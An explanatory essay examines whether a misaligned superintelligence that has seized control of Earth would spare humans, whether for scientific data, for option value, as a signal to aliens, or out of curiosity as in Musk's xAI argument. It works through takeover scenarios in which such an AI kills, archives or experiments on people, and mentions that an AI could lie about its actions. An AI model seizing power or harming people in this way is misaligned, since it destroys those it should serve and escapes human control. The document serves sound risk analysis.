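# Would a superintelligence keep humans alive for their information or as a signal to other agents?

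## The question and the options open to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. None exists yet, but writers on AI risk have argued for more than a decade about what one would do with people if it gained control of Earth and did not care whether they lived or died. Many expect it to kill everyone as a side effect of using the planet for other things. Others think it might spare people for reasons of its own, and two reasons come up repeatedly. One is that living humans provide scientific data that the AI could not easily replace. The other is that sparing its makers might help the AI persuade other powerful agents, such as alien civilizations or the AIs it later builds, that it is safe to deal with.

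The AI faces this choice only after it has taken over. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a forum post that estimates how many people would die in a takeover, defines one as an outcome in which AIs flagrantly act against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilizations, without acquiring it through deals with humans that they go on to honour. After that, people have no means to resist and little to bargain with. The AI has four broad options.

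| Option | Who is alive afterwards | What the AI can still do later |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Leave the population alive | Everyone | Switch to any other option |
| (b) Keep a living sample | A small group | Breed from the group, study it, or archive it |
| (c) Scan and archive everyone, then let them die | Nobody | Rebuild or simulate people, as far as the record allows |
| (d) Keep nothing | Nobody | Use whatever it happened to learn about humans earlier |

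Each row covers a range of outcomes. Leaving the population alive could mean leaving Earth as it is or moving everyone into shelters while industry boils the oceans. In either case, people might lack freedom or comfort. A *living sample* is a small group that the AI keeps for study or display while the rest of humanity dies. Its members might live in anything from a nature reserve to a laboratory.

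An *archive* is a stored record of humans (brain scans, genomes, cultural records) that outlasts the living population. An *emulation* is a running computer model of a particular brain, made from a scan. An AI with good enough scans in its archive could start emulations whenever it had a use for them, so option (c) covers everything from an archive that is never read to a whole society of digital people. Whether those people would count as survivors is partly a matter of definition. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an upload as a death unless the person agrees to it or would agree on reflection. Nobody consents in option (c), so by that definition it kills at least everyone who would have objected.

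The table runs roughly from the most reversible choice to the least. An AI that leaves people alive can archive them later, but it cannot reverse killing them without keeping a record. *Option value* is the value of postponing an irreversible act while its consequences are uncertain, and it gives an unsure AI some reason to start at the top of the table. The strength of that reason depends on how much a good archive could later restore.

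### Indifference and the two kinds of value

The AI in this scenario is *misaligned*, meaning that its final goals give human survival and welfare little or no weight, though it need not hate anyone. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. Some people expect moral insight to arrive along with intelligence, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom call anthropomorphism. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed the economist Caplan (2016) to say which part of the case for danger he denied, Caplan granted at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

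A superintelligence misaligned in this sense would not give humans *terminal value*, which means caring about them for their own sake, but they could still have *instrumental value*, which means helping it achieve some other goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, illustrates the difference with egg farming. Farmers keep hens because they have no more efficient way to make eggs. According to MIRI's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, this instrumental value led factory farms to house the birds in wretched conditions, since those were the cheapest, and led breeders to replace the chickens of a thousand years ago with faster layers. Pressure for kinder treatment comes from people who give the chickens terminal value. Instrumental value kept chickens in existence, but it didn't make them comfortable or protect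 any particular bird, and it would end if someone found a cheaper source of eggs. People who had only instrumental value to a superintelligence would be in the same position.

Most of the instrumental reasons one might think of for keeping humans would not apply to a superintelligence. It would not need human workers or advisers, because by assumption it outperforms them. MIRI's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* gives the early example of chess, where a human and an AI playing together beat a human alone but lose to the AI alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's often diagnose worse than the AI does by itself. A superintelligence would not need humans for a second opinion either, since it could design a range of artificial minds far more varied than human ones and cheaper to run. The chess and medical examples come from narrow tasks and would be weak evidence about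 present-day work in general, but an AI that is better at everything would, almost by definition, not need human help.

A superintelligence could still have a use for humans because they are human, even if it has no use for their abilities. However intelligent it is, some facts about how an evolved, technological species behaves are facts about humans in particular. Such facts might carry *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do at its goals because it can learn something before it acts. The AI also can't spare its creators by keeping something else alive in their place. Their survival might therefore serve as a *costly signal*, an act that shows an agent's type because agents of another type would lose too much by copying it. The audience could be aliens or a *successor*, meaning a later version of the AI, or a new agent it builds, that may come to hold power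 over it. Information and signalling are therefore the two instrumental reasons that deserve close examination.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

An AI that gives people no weight still has uses for the things that keep them alive. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and people live on a planet full of both. Caplan quotes Yudkowsky's point that an AI built to make paperclips does not hate you, but it could turn your atoms into paperclips, so leaving you alive means giving up some paperclips. The AI could also kill people without using their bodies. Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, and if it filled the continents with factories, the waste heat or the loss of farmland would kill people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists boiling oceans, a dismantled biosphere and a dismantled planet among the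 possible causes of death, along with the chance that people would get mildly in the way.

An indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. A common reply is that the biosphere holds very little energy by the standards of the solar system, so the AI could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone, but it would have reason to take both. It could leave a gap in its solar collectors to keep Earth lit, but it would have to design and maintain that gap, and an indifferent AI would have no motive to do so.

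There is a separate worry about rivals. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, with different goals, and the first might find it easier to remove the builders than to guard against what they could make. I̶t̶

 is a weaker reason once the AI's control is complete, because a system able to rearrange a planet could presumably also keep people away from advanced computers. Still, it counts against living humans and not against an archive, since stored scans cannot build anything.

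*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* rejects the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. It guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die, with a 25% chance of extinction, but the post describes itself as low-effort notes, so these figures deserve little weight. It agrees that an AI with full power, no concern for people and no outside incentive to spare them would leave no survivors, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. The lower estimate rests on the chance that the AI does have some motive to spare people, either because it cares about them slightly or because some other agent gives it an incentive to keep them alive. The odds would also improve if the AI had no interest in rapid growth, though only slightly according to the post, since its other activities might kill people anyway.

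A superintelligence might care slightly about people as a terminal value, but arguments about data or signals don't affect whether it would. Without such care, it would keep humans alive only if doing so served its goals better than not doing so.

### What a reason for keeping humans has to show

A superintelligence would have reason to keep humans alive only if living humans served its goal better than an archive would, and better than other uses of the same resources. It is easy to think of something living humans could do for it, but being useful does not by itself meet this condition.

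The second half of this test is opportunity cost, which here means whatever the AI could have achieved elsewhere with the food, land, sunlight and time that keeping people would take. The total at stake is its *reachable resources*, all the matter and energy that an expanding civilization from Earth could ever collect. MIRI puts the requirement strongly, saying that humans would have to be the best way for the AI to achieve some preference it has. Keeping humans would only have to be better than the next best use of the same resources. Similarly, a government that funds an observatory need not think it the best thing money can buy, only better than whatever else the same money would have bought. How hard this standard is to meet depends on what the AI wants and on how quickly its other projects run into diminishing returns.

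The comparison with an archive is the part that people more often forget. Living humans beat an archive only if

benefit of living humans − benefit of the archive > cost of living humans − cost of the archive

Suppose, with invented numbers, that living humans would give the AI 100 units of benefit but use resources worth 10, while an archive would give 95 units and use resources worth 1. Keeping humans alive would yield a net gain of 90, but the AI would still let them die because the archive would yield 94. To change that choice, living humans would have to provide more than 9 units of benefit that the archive could not. Any benefit that scans would provide equally well would make no difference. Showing that humans need few resources is therefore not enough, because they must still offer the AI something that the archive cannot.

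Options (a) and (b) need separate arguments too. An AI that wanted biological data might have good reason to keep a few thousand people alive but none to keep the other eight billion. Anyone arguing that it would keep the whole population has to explain why more people, or these particular people, would add enough to justify the extra resources.

### How the debate developed

Most of the discussion has taken place on internet forums, and much of it takes the form of letters to the AI itself. In 2012, contributors to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, discussed whether an AI would always need something from humans. The discussion was part of the preparation for Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013). One contributor proposed that superintelligences would keep humans as objects of study. Alexey Turchin later wrote a long message to future AIs about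 the instrumental reasons for sparing humanity, which had reached version 0.79 by September 2021. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is a letter that draws on Turchin's message, and *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) is a revised version of that letter. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller (2023) put humanity's chances of survival at ten to forty percent, and his best hope was that unaligned AIs would see a practical benefit in preserving people. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assembled by MIRI staff, presents the case against at length. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a forum post that quotes the supplement and replies to it, restates the case for sparing humans as a hedge against meeting other civilizations.

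## The case for keeping living humans as scientific data

An AI that wants only to make gold atoms has no interest in people, but it would care about anything that could stop it making gold. Once it controls Earth, the greatest remaining danger might be another civilization expanding from another star. The scientific case for keeping humans starts from that danger:

1. An AI with an ambitious goal will expand into space, because nearly all of its reachable resources lie far from Earth.
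2. It may meet aliens there, or AIs that aliens built.
3. Such a rival could take resources from it or destroy it, so the AI would gain a lot from predicting rivals better.
4. Humanity is the only evolved species that the AI knows to have built an advanced AI, which makes humans its best evidence about how such species behave.
5. Living humans hold some of that evidence, and the AI would lose it by killing them.

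The contributor who proposed this in 2012 applied it even to a gold atom maximiser with no trace of human values. They expected a broad range of superintelligences to study their own origins intensely, but did not claim that all would, or even 99% of those that people are likely to build.

The first three steps are plausible. The AI doesn't have to be confident that aliens exist, and the argument in *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* likewise requires only a non-negligible probability that they do. Suppose the AI has to decide how much of the matter in each new star system to use for defence. If it uses too little, it could lose the system, and if it uses too much, it wastes matter it could have turned into gold. Knowing what rivals tend to want and how they fight would help it avoid both mistakes.

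The fourth step is also reasonable. Humans are one example of evolution producing cooperation, war and technology in the same species. They also show how such a species builds an AI, including how carefully it works and what goals it gives the AI by accident. An alien AI's goals probably came from its makers' methods, so knowing how human methods went wrong could help predict what alien AIs want. Most of the dispute is over the fifth step, especially why the people have to be alive.

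### Rerunning human history

The AI cannot work out from its own existence how often evolution on other planets leads to AIs. Any AI whose makers evolved will find that an evolved species built it, however rare such species are. To estimate how often this happens, the AI would have to learn how easily its own history could have turned out differently.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) suggests that a superintelligence would simulate the human past to estimate how likely its own development was. That estimate would help it quantify the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large and old universe shows no sign of aliens. The simulations would also give it a model of the kinds of alien AI it might meet.

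For example, the AI might start a thousand simulated Earths in 1900, each with slightly different conditions. Suppose 300 of them build an AI, 500 lose industrial civilization in a war, and 200 stagnate. The AI then has a rough estimate of how often an industrial species builds an AI, along with 300 examples of what gets built. Simulations that begin with early apes or the first cells would give estimates for earlier stages. The AI could combine these estimates with a count of Earth-like planets to estimate how many rivals to expect.

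Turchin warns that such simulations may be harder if the AI kills humans early in its development. He does not explain why, but the best reason is probably that the AI could no longer run new tests of its simulations against real people. While humans were alive, it could put them in some situation, compare what they do with what the simulated people do, and correct the model behind the simulation.

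However, the AI would no longer need living people to calibrate its simulations once the simulated people behaved like real ones in every situation it cares about. Some defenders of the argument reply that a powerful AI would keep simulating its history down to individual minds, since running many detailed simulations is often the best way to make predictions. That may be right, but it would give the AI a reason to keep simulated people, and it would protect living people only if one treats the two as equivalent.

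The simulated people might not have good lives either, because accurate reruns of history would include its famines and wars. Turchin expects that the owner of a simulation about the first AI would switch it off as soon as events went wrong. Living humans could expect to be treated no better than farmed hens, unless comfort or long lives improved the data.

Turchin also proposes that the AI could keep some humans as an asset and trade information about them with alien AIs. This might be the more valuable use. The AI already has humanity as its one example of a species that built an AI, but an alien AI would gain a second example, and would learn more from it than from further detail about the first. However, it would be much easier to send a file than a person to a buyer many light years away.

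### How much there is to learn

The main objection to the alien argument in 2012 was that research has diminishing returns. As the AI puts more resources into modelling aliens, each additional unit yields fewer insights, and fewer still that it can act on. Another critic thought the AI would get more than enough data from studying humans for one generation, a very short time for an AI that might last billions of years. The argument's defender estimated that humans would stay informative for billions of years, because they are such a large and deep clue about a potentially deadly threat.

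A small calculation with invented numbers supports the critics. Suppose the AI wants to predict how readily an unknown alien civilization goes to war, and its only data is on humans. Its prediction can be wrong because it has measured humans badly or because the aliens differ from humans. Assume that the difference between species adds 100 to the expected squared error however long the AI studies people, and that poor measurement adds 100 divided by the number of generations it studies.

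| Generations studied | Error from poor measurement | Error because aliens differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| No limit | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Studying ten generations instead of one removes 90 units of error. After a hundred generations, all further study combined can remove only one more unit. Humanity is a single case however many people it contains, so studying it more closely cannot show how much civilizations differ from one another.

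A defender could answer that humans keep changing, so later generations would count as new cases. But the AI wants to know about independent species on their way to building a first AI, and humans would no longer be one after the takeover. People who knew that a superintelligence ruled them would mostly teach it how captives behave. The AI could avoid this by hiding, or by raising people in a staged world where they believed no AI had been built yet. But a staged world needs only as many people as the experiment requires, and the AI would have to reset it each time they got close to building their own AI.

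A better reply is that returns can diminish without reaching zero. The critic who raised the objection concluded that such research would take up only a tiny share of an interstellar civilization's resources, but a tiny share of a galaxy could still support everyone now alive many times over. If the AI devoted that share to living humans, diminishing returns would not threaten them. The objection still matters because the AI could choose to use those resources for other research instead.

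### Better subjects than humans

Critics of the 2012 proposal named several subjects that might teach the AI more for the same resources. It could study other AIs and their histories, which would take few extra resources because those AIs would exist anyway. If AIs tend to replace the species that build them, most powerful aliens are also AIs, and other AIs would be better evidence about them than humans are. AIs can also differ from one another much more than humans do.

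The AI could instead create new life forms to test particular ideas. For example, it could create a solitary species to see whether it would build AIs differently from a social one, since human history contains no such case. It could also learn about the evolution of intelligence from existing animals, possibly better than from humans, whose intelligence has already evolved. And it could raise or simulate small groups of people under different conditions, which would give it many controlled histories to study instead of the single real one.

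The defender answered that human history is irreplaceable once lost, and that anyone who studies only animals or later AIs misses the most interesting part of the story. This argument has some merit, because an artificial species carries its designer's assumptions. If the AI misunderstands how evolution shapes minds, the aliens it invents will reflect the same mistake, and experiments on them may never reveal it. Humans evolved without the AI's involvement, so evidence from them can prove its theories wrong.

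That is a good reason to keep an accurate record of humanity, but a weaker reason to keep the whole population alive. The AI would want to know what humans did before the takeover, and most of the evidence for that is in documents, genes, ruins and memories. Much depends on how much of this evidence a scan can capture. The defender also said that experiments that create living humans would mostly be fine, and that the AI would probably keep a whole chunk of the ecosystem. That would avoid human extinction, but it is much closer to keeping a living sample than to sparing eight billion people. The defender also accepted that human history would matter less once the AI had met advanced aliens, because it could then study them directly.

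MIRI's efficiency test for other uses of humans extends this objection to research. Its staff add that optimists tend to start with an outcome they like and then look for a reason an AI would want it. The staff recommend starting with what the AI wants and asking how it could get more of that efficiently.

This may well describe how people come to believe such arguments, but it doesn't show that any given argument is wrong. MIRI also points out that there are far more scenarios in which the AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilization. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the reason given in the alien argument would apply to AIs with many different goals. The efficiency test is a stronger objection. An AI that wanted informative subjects could choose among all the minds and organisms it was able to make, and a free human society of eight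 billion people would have to serve its purpose better than any of them. Such a society might do so for a while, as the only real example, but it is hard to see why it would for billions of years.

### A comparison with drug research

Economists have had a similar argument about whether drug companies have a strong reason to pay for conserving wild species. Many drugs come from chemicals that plants and animals make, so any species might contain the next one. The comparison with humans is only an analogy, but the economists worked out how the value of one more subject depends on what else there is to study, which the forum discussion left vague.

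Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, modelled a company that tests species one after another until it finds what it needs. One more species is worth something only if all the others fail. If each test costs *c*, each species has a probability *p* of success, and a success is worth *R*, then adding one species to a collection of *n* others is worth

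(pR − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

An extra species is worth the expected profit from testing it, multiplied by the probability that none of the others worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success is worth a million, tests are free and there are 10,000 other species. If one species in a hundred has the right chemical, the company will almost certainly find it elsewhere, so the extra species is worth practically nothing. If one in a million has it, the extra species is worth about 1. The extra species is worth most when about one in ten thousand has the chemical, but even then it is worth only about 37. Using estimates for real drug research, Simpson, Sedjo and Reid concluded that a company would pay at most about $20 a hectare to protect land in western Ecuador, the most valuable area they considered.

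Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that companies do not search at random. A researcher who knows some ecology and chemistry tests the most promising species first, and these are worth much more than the average species. Their estimate for western Ecuador was about $9,000 a hectare. Costello and Ward (2006), in *Search, Bioprospecting and Biodiversity Conservation*, found that most of the gap between the two teams' estimates came from the numbers they had put into their models, and thought that drug research was unlikely to pay for much conservation.

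On this comparison, humanity as a whole looks like one of Rausser and Small's promising leads, because the AI knows of no other species that built an AI. An individual person is closer to a randomly chosen plant in the 1996 model. The AI can probably learn the same facts about human behaviour from many other people, and a fact that only one person in eight billion displays is unlikely to matter for predicting aliens. The economics therefore supports keeping good information about humans but gives very little support for keeping everyone alive.

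When a rainforest plant goes extinct before anyone has studied it, its chemistry is usually lost. The analogy fails in one important respect, because a superintelligence could record humans in great detail before they went extinct. It would then lose only what the record left out.

### Whether an AI needs fresh human data

Another version of the scientific case, which does not depend on humans resembling aliens, treats learning as compression. On this view, an agent understands the world by finding short patterns that summarise it, and an AI that trains on its own simulations discovers only the consequences of what it already knows. To learn something new, it needs complex material from outside, and most of the universe is empty space or fairly simple stars. Life on Earth, and human civilization above all, is the richest source of complexity yet found.

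The usual illustration is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet a screwdriver maximiser expanding from the other direction. Finding a pattern it has missed in human life might give it an edge in the contest, so destroying humanity would destroy training data. Interference would contaminate the data, so the AI might quietly leave Earth, build its industry elsewhere and watch. If correct, this argument would favour leaving the whole population alive and free, which the alien argument does not. Supporters cite human precedents, such as sterilising Mars probes and restricting contact with isolated islanders in the Nicobar Islands.

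People who find this argument persuasive often draw an analogy to language models that get worse when they train on their own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect, which they called model collapse, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. The later versions lost rare material first and eventually produced repetitive nonsense.

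Model collapse does not show that an AI would need to keep humans alive for new data. In the same study, the damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers add synthetic data to the original data and discard nothing. They proved for a simple statistical model that the error then stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, and they found the same pattern in experiments with models of text, images and molecules. The only human data needed to avoid collapse in these studies was the original data, which an archive would preserve.

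Recent AI training also suggests that a system can learn from material it generates itself. DeepSeek-AI (2025), the Chinese company behind *DeepSeek-R1*, trained one version of its model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers. The company gave this version no human examples of how to reason through the problems, yet the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Zhao, Wu, Yue and colleagues (2025) went further in *Absolute Zero* by having the model invent its own programming tasks and running the code to check its answers.

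Both systems had already learned from huge quantities of human text, so neither shows that an AI could get started without people. But a superintelligence that had taken over Earth would be long past that point. These results also concern mathematics and code, where a program can check answers without human help. An AI can't learn how a real alien species behaves through self-play. For questions like that, it needs outside evidence, though it could get some from other planets, physics experiments and the rest of Earth's life, as well as from humans.

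The compression argument also overlooks that complex data is not necessarily useful. A large cloud of gas contains an enormous amount of detail, but that detail would not help an AI make paperclips. The AI needs patterns that improve its decisions, and after a while most new human conversations would be variations on ones it had already recorded. If it wanted surprising behaviour for its own sake, it could probably build organisms or chaotic machines that surprised it more often. Supporters correctly reply that such creations would not be independent of the AI, but independence is useful only where it affects something the AI wants to know.

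### Waiting to find out

A superintelligence might later find a use for living humans that justifies the resources needed to keep them alive, even if nobody can name one now. Turchin argues that an AI's picture of the world will change as it learns, and that it may come to regret having killed everyone. He recommends that it postpone every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has a complete model of the universe, whichever happens first. *Epistle to the Successor* makes the same appeal, saying that if humanity survives, the AI may later discover reasons for keeping it.

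This argument applies even if humans are not useful now and probably never will be. Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the underlying economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a paper on whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should be less willing to develop the area than a simple comparison of average benefits would suggest, because development gives up the chance to use the new information.

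The model has two periods, and the numbers used here to apply it to the AI are invented. The resources that humans use are worth 4 units to the AI in each period. At the start of the second period, the AI learns whether living humans have some important use. There is a 10% chance that they do, in which case keeping them in the second period is worth 60 units, and a 90% chance that keeping them is worth nothing.

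| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone and keep no record | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Commit now to keeping people alive in both periods | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep people alive, then decide | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Make a perfect archive, kill everyone, then decide whether to rebuild them | 4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |

If the AI had to commit at the start, it would kill everyone, since that yields 8 and keeping people alive yields an average of 6. If it can wait, it does better by keeping people alive for one period. It then has a 10% chance of gaining 60 and a 90% chance of taking the 4 units of resources instead, for an average of 9.6. This is the option-value argument, and it works if the last row is left out.

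If the AI can use an archive to rebuild people perfectly with no extra resources, killing them is no longer irreversible from its point of view. It can use their resources in the first period and still have the same choice in the second, so it gains 13.6. With a perfect archive, keeping people alive in the first period is worse for the AI unless doing so takes no resources or making the archive takes as many resources as keeping them alive.

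Suppose instead that people rebuilt from the archive would provide only half of the 60 units. The archive is then worth 10.6 in total, which still beats waiting. If they would provide only a quarter, it is worth 9.1 and the AI would keep people alive. In general, waiting is better only when

probability that humans prove useful × value that the archive would lose > value of the resources that humans use while the AI waits

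With these numbers, the archive has to lose more than two thirds of the value before the AI prefers to wait. If humans used resources worth only 1 unit in each period, the threshold would fall to a sixth. Rebuilding a population might also take more resources than sparing it, and the difference would count as part of the archive's loss. So the option-value argument is serious if humans need very few resources and archives preserve their value poorly, but irreversibility alone isn't enough to support it.

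Turchin treats killing as the choice that closes off options, but waiting closes off some too. If the AI leaves sunlight uncollected so that people can live on Earth, it can never recover that sunlight. In the example, this loss is the 4 units it gives up in the first period.

He also suggests that working out whether to kill humanity might take more computing power than the AI would gain from human atoms, so it might as well spare people and decide later. That could be true of a young AI with little computing power to spare. But a superintelligence planning to cross a galaxy would want to answer many of the same questions about aliens and the future anyway, and could then reuse the answers to decide what to do with humans.

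Uncertainty would also protect humans only temporarily. An AI that keeps humans in case they turn out to be useful would have a strong incentive to find out whether they are, and once it was confident that they weren't, it would have no further reason to wait. Turchin's rule could delay this for a very long time if the AI takes millions of years to explore the universe, but he does not rely on it completely. If the AI has to kill humanity, he asks it to do so as late as possible and reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them.

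## The claim that a curious AI would find humans too interesting to destroy

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has proposed building an AI that wants knowledge for its own sake, unlike one that studies people to predict aliens. He expects a curious AI to keep humanity alive because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

Musk gave an early version of the argument in April 2023, when he announced a planned chatbot called TruthGPT. The Decoder (2023) reported that he thought an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out an interesting part of it, just as people would not exterminate chimpanzees. When he launched xAI that July, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Fortune (2023) also quotes him comparing humanity with the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids, which he thought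 were probably less interesting even when combined. He preferred curiosity to moral rules because anyone who programs morality into an AI has to choose whose morality to use.

Musk defended the idea at greater length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI committed to that mission would want to see where humanity goes. In his view, killing everyone would free material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. He made a similar case to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that aired in October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, he expected a curious AI to see human civilization as a valuable sample, and compared our likely position to that of chimpanzees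 in a nature reserve.

In December 2026 Musk offered two further reasons, neither of which depends on curiosity. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports his suggestion that humans are resilient and could serve as a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be fragile. This instrumental reason is weak if a superintelligence can build sturdier backups than people. In 虎嗅网's translation of the same interview, he also proposed that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. An AI with that goal would protect people whether or not it found them interesting.

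Musk does not claim that any of this is certain. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and he joked to Isaacson, "I hope AI is nice to us", according to the Hindustan Times article *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'*.

### What the argument needs

The scientific case for keeping humans applies to an AI with almost any ambitious goal, including one nobody intended, while Musk's argument applies only if a developer succeeds in making the AI value understanding for its own sake. But an AI with that goal would have no point at which it stopped studying people, whereas a gold maximiser would stop once further facts no longer helped it make gold. The curious AI might want to know how human music develops over the next million years even if the answer is useless.

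People would still have only instrumental value to this AI. A developer could therefore get exactly the goal they intended and still have built an AI that doesn't care about people. Whether people survive depends on three premises:

1. The AI ends up valuing understanding for its own sake.
2. Humans are unusually informative, compared with whatever else the AI could study or build.
3. They are more informative alive and free than dead, captive or simulated.

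### Whether a developer could instil curiosity

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk within days of the launch, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the idea of a curious AI but doubted that anyone could build one on purpose. Developers train AIs by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, but many different goals can produce the behaviour they reward. An AI in training might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala, send probes to the moons of Neptune and pass every other test of curiosity without having the goal its developers intended.

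Alexander gives three examples of what might go wrong. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and destroy it because an empty solar system is easy to know completely. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people from having children because children would make the world more complicated. Or it might measure interest by a mathematical definition of complexity on which random noise scores higher than people. All three AIs would behave well until they had enough power to do otherwise.

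Patel also objected that some Soviet and Nazi physicists were excellent at finding the truth about physics, but nobody would want to give them control of the future for that reason. Musk replied that many of them were trapped in systems they did not believe in. He added that an AI will have to be truthful about the world because its rockets and engines must work, and that "reality is the best verifier." Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done.

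Musk's answer supports the claim that a capable AI will have accurate beliefs, but the argument requires an AI that wants accurate beliefs for their own sake. The two are easy to confuse because even an AI that only wanted to maximise gold would need accurate beliefs to build working rockets. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* from their online supplement. Chess programs win without feeling the dedication that drives human players, and a superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses without anything like curiosity. Developers could therefore learn almost nothing from an AI's scientific success about whether it shared xAI's mission.

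Another page of the supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, argues that Musk's plan has already gone wrong. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that xAI could not predict how Grok would respond to an instruction, but weaker evidence about the goals of a future superintelligence, since the supplement also holds that an AI's early behaviour has little bearing on its later goals.

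Musk's fallback argument is that trying to instil curiosity is better than not trying. That is probably true, but a developer who can instil curiosity could presumably instil a different goal. Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas nobody could call off an AI whose only goal was curiosity. He also notes that companies can test obedience on today's commercial products, while watching an AI do office work reveals little about how a curious superintelligence would behave.

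Another of Musk's reasons to avoid training an AI to be good was the Waluigi effect, the idea that an AI that learns what good behaviour is can easily flip into doing the reverse. It is named after a video game character who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. Alexander found little evidence for the effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and in his tests it refused to praise Hitler even after he had got it to compliment other historical figures. If the effect were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, because a curious AI could flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

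### Whether humans are interesting enough

Musk usually compares humans with rocks. He told Patel that Mars is "kind of boring" next to Earth. But an AI that controlled Earth could make other things out of the same matter, and Patel asked why it would find humans more interesting than anything it could turn them into. According to the supplement, some other use of our matter and energy, such as building other minds, would always be more interesting. Alexander asks whether an AI would replace people with intelligent lizards after studying human flourishing for a thousand years.

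Musk's best answer was that a curious AI would want variety as well as quantity. If the AI has already built a trillion robots, one more of the same design teaches it almost nothing, while humanity is the only example of its kind. This is a reason not to trade humanity for a few more robots. Patel replied that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot, and Musk did not explain why it would still keep humans. An AI that wanted one of everything would keep humanity, but an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible from each ton of matter would do so only if nothing else taught it more.

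How long a curious AI would stay interested in humans depends on what it is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for encountering surprises, it would prefer Alexander's random noise to humans, because noise never stops being surprising. A developer could avoid this by rewarding the AI for finding patterns, since noise contains none. But such an AI will lose interest in any subject once it has found the patterns there.

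Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans hold 100 units of discoverable pattern and that the AI finds half of what remains each century. It learns 50 units in the first century, 25 in the second and about 3 in the fifth. An artificial species with only 10 units would yield 5 in its first century of study, so if the AI started studying one in the fifth century, it would learn more from that species than from humans.

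Musk could reply that people keep creating new things to learn, particularly if they spread to other planets. That reply is stronger here than in the argument about aliens, because an AI that values learning for its own sake doesn't need new human culture to resemble anything else. Humanity would stay interesting to such an AI for as long as people produced new patterns faster than its other subjects did. But a superintelligence could probably design societies that changed faster than ours.

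Musk himself told Isaacson that if we live in a simulation, "any simulations that are boring will be truncated", and concluded that the most important thing is not to be boring, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*. On that view, humanity would survive only as long as it kept the interest of an AI that learns much faster than people change.

### What a curious AI would do to people

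Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happened. Researchers have occasionally built colonies of happy, healthy rats, but once they had seen the result, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat swims before it drowns.

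*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to society. Human fiction suggests that people find conflict more interesting than harmony. An AI that shared this taste might leave poverty and disease alone to see how people cope, and stop ageing for only a few to study a society with an immortal elite. The supplement reaches a similar conclusion about an AI that found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, and calls the likely outcome horrible. These arguments show that curiosity gives an AI no reason to avoid cruelty when cruelty is informative, though they don't show that a curious AI would be cruel.

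Alexander predicted that the AI would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were in the way, and run mostly crude simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. It would then move on to other things, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

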